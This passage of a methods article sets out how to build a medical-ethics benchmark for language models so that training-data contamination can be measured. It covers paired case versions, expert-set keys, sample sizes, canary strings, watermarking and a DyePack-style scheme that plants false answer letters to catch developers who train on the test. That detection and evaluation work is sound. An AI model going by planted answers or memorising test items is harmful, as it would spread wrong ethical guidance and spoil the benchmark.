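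All twelve models in the main comparison missed the same 42 of the 500 PubMedQA questions, and 107 questions across the four tests in the study. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answer keys, and it flagged 65 of those 107 keys as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. No clinician has confirmed those judgments. The twelve models evidently hadn't memorised the published answers to these 107 questions well enough to repeat them. This doesn't rule out memorisation of other questions, because the 107 exclude any question whose faulty key even one model recalled.

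Similar evidence for ethics is harder to find. The Emory study appeared in 2026 but tested older models. CardioBench, the heart-care test, included newer models, but its answer key is doubtful. The cases that Chandak and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol have no answer key.

Comparing scores across different ethics tests is not a reliable way to measure the effect of contamination. GPT-4o got 91.1% of the multiple-choice questions in MedEthicsQA right, but only 68% of the 130 UWorld and AMBOSS questions in the Emory study. Contamination could have contributed to the 23-point gap, because some MedEthicsQA questions came from study sites with user-made flashcards. But so could the content of the Emory questions, which also cover health policy and patient communication and often ask for the most tactful of several acceptable replies. GPT-4, an older model, had scored 86.4% on the AMBOSS questions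 that Brin and colleagues used in 2023. Unless GPT-4o is worse than GPT-4, the choice of questions can change a score by more than a new generation of models does.

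## How should a test be built so that contamination can be measured?

If a test includes cases that no model has seen, researchers can measure contamination by comparing scores on those cases with scores on published ones. The design described here uses 300 published ethics cases and 300 new ones, each in three versions. Its parts already exist, mostly in tests of other subjects, but nobody seems to have combined them for medical ethics.

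### Choosing and writing the cases

The test maker should record the source of each published case and the date the case first appeared. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, is a good example of this kind of record-keeping. For every question, it lists the source's web address, the date Epstein consulted the source, the sentence that supports the answer and the date the rule took effect. The questions closest to ethics are the 13, out of 142, that concern professional obligations.

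A contamination study also needs the date of any source case, since a model may have trained on commentary on the case before anyone wrote the question.

Newly written cases can also be contaminated. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it, and they count even a private test as contaminated from the start if someone wrote it from published case reports. New ethics cases should therefore come from clinicians' own experience, with details changed to protect patients. The dilemmas Chandak and colleagues used wouldn't quite qualify, because a model drafted them from published patient cases. Translating an old question doesn't make it new either, because a model may still be able to recover the answer from the English original (*TRUCE*, 2024).

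Every case, such as the one about the nine-year-old girl with the torn spleen, then gets a reworded version and an altered-fact version. A new case of similar difficulty might involve a father who refuses insulin for a ten-year-old in a diabetic coma. The new cases also need original, reworded and altered-fact versions, because rewording also lowers models' scores on questions they have never seen.

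It is hard to tell by reading whether two sets of cases are equally difficult. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for differences in difficulty by giving 20 reference models both a public test and a comparison test, then fitting a curve that predicts the public score from the comparison score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison test, which predicts 37% on the public one. It scores 72% on the public test, so 35 points look like inflation. Among models deliberately contaminated with general benchmarks, the method caught 89% when the comparison test used reworded questions and 98% when it used new ones.

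The method works less well for old journal cases. If all the reference models have trained on the same commentaries, their inflated scores will look normal on the curve. People's answers are a better check, since few clinicians will have memorised the test.

### Letting experts set the answers

Five clinicians and ethicists answer each version without seeing the old key or the published commentary. Nobody gets two versions of the same case, because seeing one would influence their answer to the other. If at least four of the five choose the same answer, it becomes the key. If they don't, the test maker leaves that version out of the accuracy scores and reports how often each model chose each answer. The level of agreement is also a rough measure of difficulty, so the test maker can select new cases that divide experts about as much as the published ones do.

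Some cases will drop out at this stage. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used, neither option got more than 70% of the physicians' votes. Experts should agree more often on exam questions, which are meant to have an accepted answer. A panel of five is also small. If four of the five agree, the share of all experts who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%, so a second panel should check the cases with the closest votes.

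Relying on a single expert is riskier still. Epstein wrote all of AusClinBench's answer keys, and one of them, on how long to continue preventive treatment after rheumatic fever, came from a 2017 review that a 2020 guideline had replaced. Nineteen of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer, and eight were marked right for giving the outdated one. The question isn't about ethics, but an answer key based on an old commentary on consent or confidentiality could easily contain the same kind of error.

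### Running the models

All the models must answer under the same conditions, so researchers should rerun older models rather than copy their scores from earlier papers. When Epstein replaced free-text answers with fixed options in nine questions, every model's score rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Researchers must also turn off web search, and they should keep full transcripts to confirm that it was off. Angulo and colleagues point out that a test's publisher can't guarantee in advance that search will be off, because that depends on the individual run.

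Asking each question several times and averaging the results helps detect smaller differences between models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with 198 questions in which going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to make the answers steadier. At a temperature of zero, a model that leans 55 to 45 towards the right answer would get it right every time, which hides how close the choice was. Epstein set the temperature to zero for 25 of his models, which makes a run easier to repeat, but averaging is the better choice here.

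### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for two generations of a model.

| Type of item | Older model | Newer model | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, original wording | 78% | 91% | 13 |
| Published, reworded | 76% | 87% | 11 |
| Published, facts altered | 65% | 74% | 9 |
| Newly written | 74% | 82% | 8 |

The newer model gained 13 points on the published cases and 8 on cases that neither model could have seen. Exposure to the test can't explain the 8-point gain. If the two sets are equally difficult, the extra 5 points on the published cases are the best estimate of how much score inflation grew from the older model to the newer one.

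Two of those 5 points disappear when the published cases are reworded, which suggests exact-item exposure if rewording the new cases lowers both models' scores by the same amount. The other 3 points remain after rewording, which is consistent with source-case exposure. A single average of the four rows would show a rise of about 10 points without separating these effects.

### How many cases are enough?

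Small ethics tests can't support such fine distinctions. Suppose a model gets 18 of 20 questions right, which is about as many ethics questions as MedQA's test set contains. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the model's true accuracy, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. For p = 0.9 and n = 20, this runs from 70% to 97%.

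Comparing two groups of unrelated questions takes far more. To distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, offers free software for calculations like this and reanalyses a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions. After a correction for all 36 possible comparisons between models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were still too small to distinguish from chance.

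Paired versions of the same case need fewer. With unrelated questions, one group may be easier by luck, but two versions of one case share most of what makes it hard or easy. Only the cases where the model's result changes provide any evidence. If b is the share it gets right only in the original wording, c is the share it gets right only in the new wording, and d = b − c, then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − d²) / d².

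If b is 8% and c is 3%, detecting the 5-point fall takes about 340 cases, each tested in both wordings. If the two results were unrelated, b would be 13.5% and c would be 8.5%, and the formula would again give 680 cases. Miller recommends pairing for the same reason when two models answer the same questions.

Pairing can't remove the differences between published and new cases, because the two sets contain different cases. Suppose that one result in five changes between the two generations. Detecting the extra 5-point rise in the invented table would then take about 1,200 published cases and 1,200 new ones. With 300 of each, the 95% range for that difference would run from −2 to +12 points. The proposed test could reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, but detecting one of 3 points would take more than 3,000 cases of each kind. The number of cases needed is a serious limit, because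 the estimates from rebuilt medical questions were mostly below 4 points.

These figures also assume that the cases are independent. PrinciplismQA has 1,466 open-ended questions but only 677 cases, and a model that misunderstands a case may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that ignoring such groups shrank the standard error on one reading test to a third of its proper size. The remedy is to treat each case, with all its versions and repeated answers, as one unit. For a similar reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

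### Sending private cases to a company's model

The new cases have to stay private, and so do the reworded and altered versions of the published ones. But testing a closed model means sending the cases to its provider, which might train later models on them.

Epstein tested 25 of his 28 models through a service that let him refuse data collection. He reached the other three, all Claude models, through a subscription to Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which offered no such control for individual calls. He sent all 142 questions that way, including 112 he had kept private. He acknowledges that he can't guarantee they will stay out of Anthropic's future training data.

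This can't have affected the scores Epstein reported, since the models had already finished training. There is also no evidence that Anthropic used the questions. But if the questions did leak, some of the answers leaked too, because Epstein asked each question a second time together with the rule that settles it, and for 37 questions the rule includes at least part of the answer word for word.

Researchers can keep a provider from training on their test cases by running open models on their own computers. For closed models, they should use an account that excludes their data from training, although they have to trust the provider to respect that setting. If a model has no such setting, they should send it only cases they are about to publish anyway.

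### Noticing a leak

Publishing the new cases in stages makes it easier to detect exposure. The test maker could release 100 of the 300 cases after the first year and keep the other 200 private. If later models improve much more on the released cases, exposure is the likely cause, though sets of this size can't reliably reveal a gap smaller than about 15 points. Comparing scores on the two sets before the release provides a baseline. Epstein's models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on his 30 public questions than on the private ones, so a later model that did equally well on both might already have benefited from exposure.

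Each released file should also contain a canary string, a unique run of characters. Developers can use it to filter the file out of their training data, and a model that reproduces the string has almost certainly trained on some text containing it. The best-known string comes from BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it. That doesn't prove that they trained on BIG-bench's questions, because other tests and blog posts have copied the string, so an ethics test should use its own string rather than copy an existing one.

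The same post reports that Google doesn't filter by these strings and instead looks for the text of benchmark questions. A commenter who claims direct knowledge of Gemini calls this the stronger method because it also catches copies without the string. It seems better suited to exam questions, which students copy onto flashcards one at a time. Using both methods would be better still. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* notes that marker strings won't stop a developer who wants to train on the test, and searching for question text won't either.

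Planted answers can expose a developer who has trained a model on the test. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) added odd phrases such as "Trust your intuition" to some questions in a test file. They assigned each phrase a random answer letter and marked that letter as correct wherever the phrase appeared. A model trained on the file tends to choose the planted letter, while any other model can match it only by chance.

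Because the letters are random, the test maker can calculate the risk of a false accusation exactly. With B phrases and K answer options, the chance that an unexposed model matches at least t of the planted letters is

P = Σ (from i = t to B) C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i),

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases from B. For an ethics test with four options and eight phrases, the chance of matching all eight is about 1 in 65,000, and the chance of matching six or more is 0.4%.

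In a demonstration on general-knowledge questions, Llama 2 7B chose the planted letter 9.2% of the time before training on the file and 97.5% afterwards. Cheng and colleagues trained their models directly on the test, so the method might miss a file that appeared once among trillions of words of training data. It also doesn't work for tests that are already public, such as MedEthicsQA.

Planting wrong answers in an ethics test carries an extra risk, because a model trained on the test might learn, for example, that a husband can overrule his wife's refusal of a blood transfusion. The planted questions should be harmless, such as a choice among four equally suitable times for a family meeting, and the test maker should leave them out of the score.

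A watermark can reveal contamination without the use of false answers. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), a language model rephrases the questions before release in a way that leaves a statistical trace in models that train on them. In small models, the method detected contamination that had raised scores on a science test by 5%, with a p-value below 0.001. For an ethics test, experts would have to check that the rephrasing hadn't changed the right answer.

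### Costs and outside checking

The new cases would probably take the most work. If physicians rejected drafts as often as they did for Chandak and colleagues, 300 new cases would require 660 drafts, although physicians might reject ordinary exam questions less often than dilemmas. Having five experts answer all 1,800 versions, at two minutes per answer, would take another 300 hours of their combined time.

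A question bank's licence might forbid publishing the questions, rewording them or sending them to a model's provider. The test maker needs permission for all three, or should choose cases with open licences. A study without permission to publish the text could still report each question's number in the bank, its date and the models' results, so that other subscribers could look up the questions.

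The strongest objection to private cases is that outsiders can't check them for wrong keys or for options that give the answer away. Epstein doesn't share his private questions or the models' full answers, so readers have to trust him on most of the test. The outdated rheumatic fever key was in a public question, where any reader could have spotted it. He plans to have two other general practitioners review the keys, but until then only he can find a similar mistake in the 112 private questions.

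Staged release limits this problem because outsiders can eventually check every case. That makes it better than permanent secrecy, since a faulty answer key can distort a score as badly as contamination can. Until the private cases are released, independent reviewers could inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. The test maker could also publish a hash of the case file, a short code that changes if anyone edits it. After the release, anyone could use the hash to confirm that the published cases are the ones the models answered.

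Even a private test should come with a public account of its contamination checks. Angulo and colleagues offer a short form for this, which allows "unknown" as an answer because outsiders often can't find out what a closed model was trained on. They also had two people look for such information in 38 evaluation papers, developers' reports and similar documents. Only 5% fully described their checks for test questions in the training data, and none fully described a check for source material. The two readers often disagreed on how to classify a document, so these percentages are rough.
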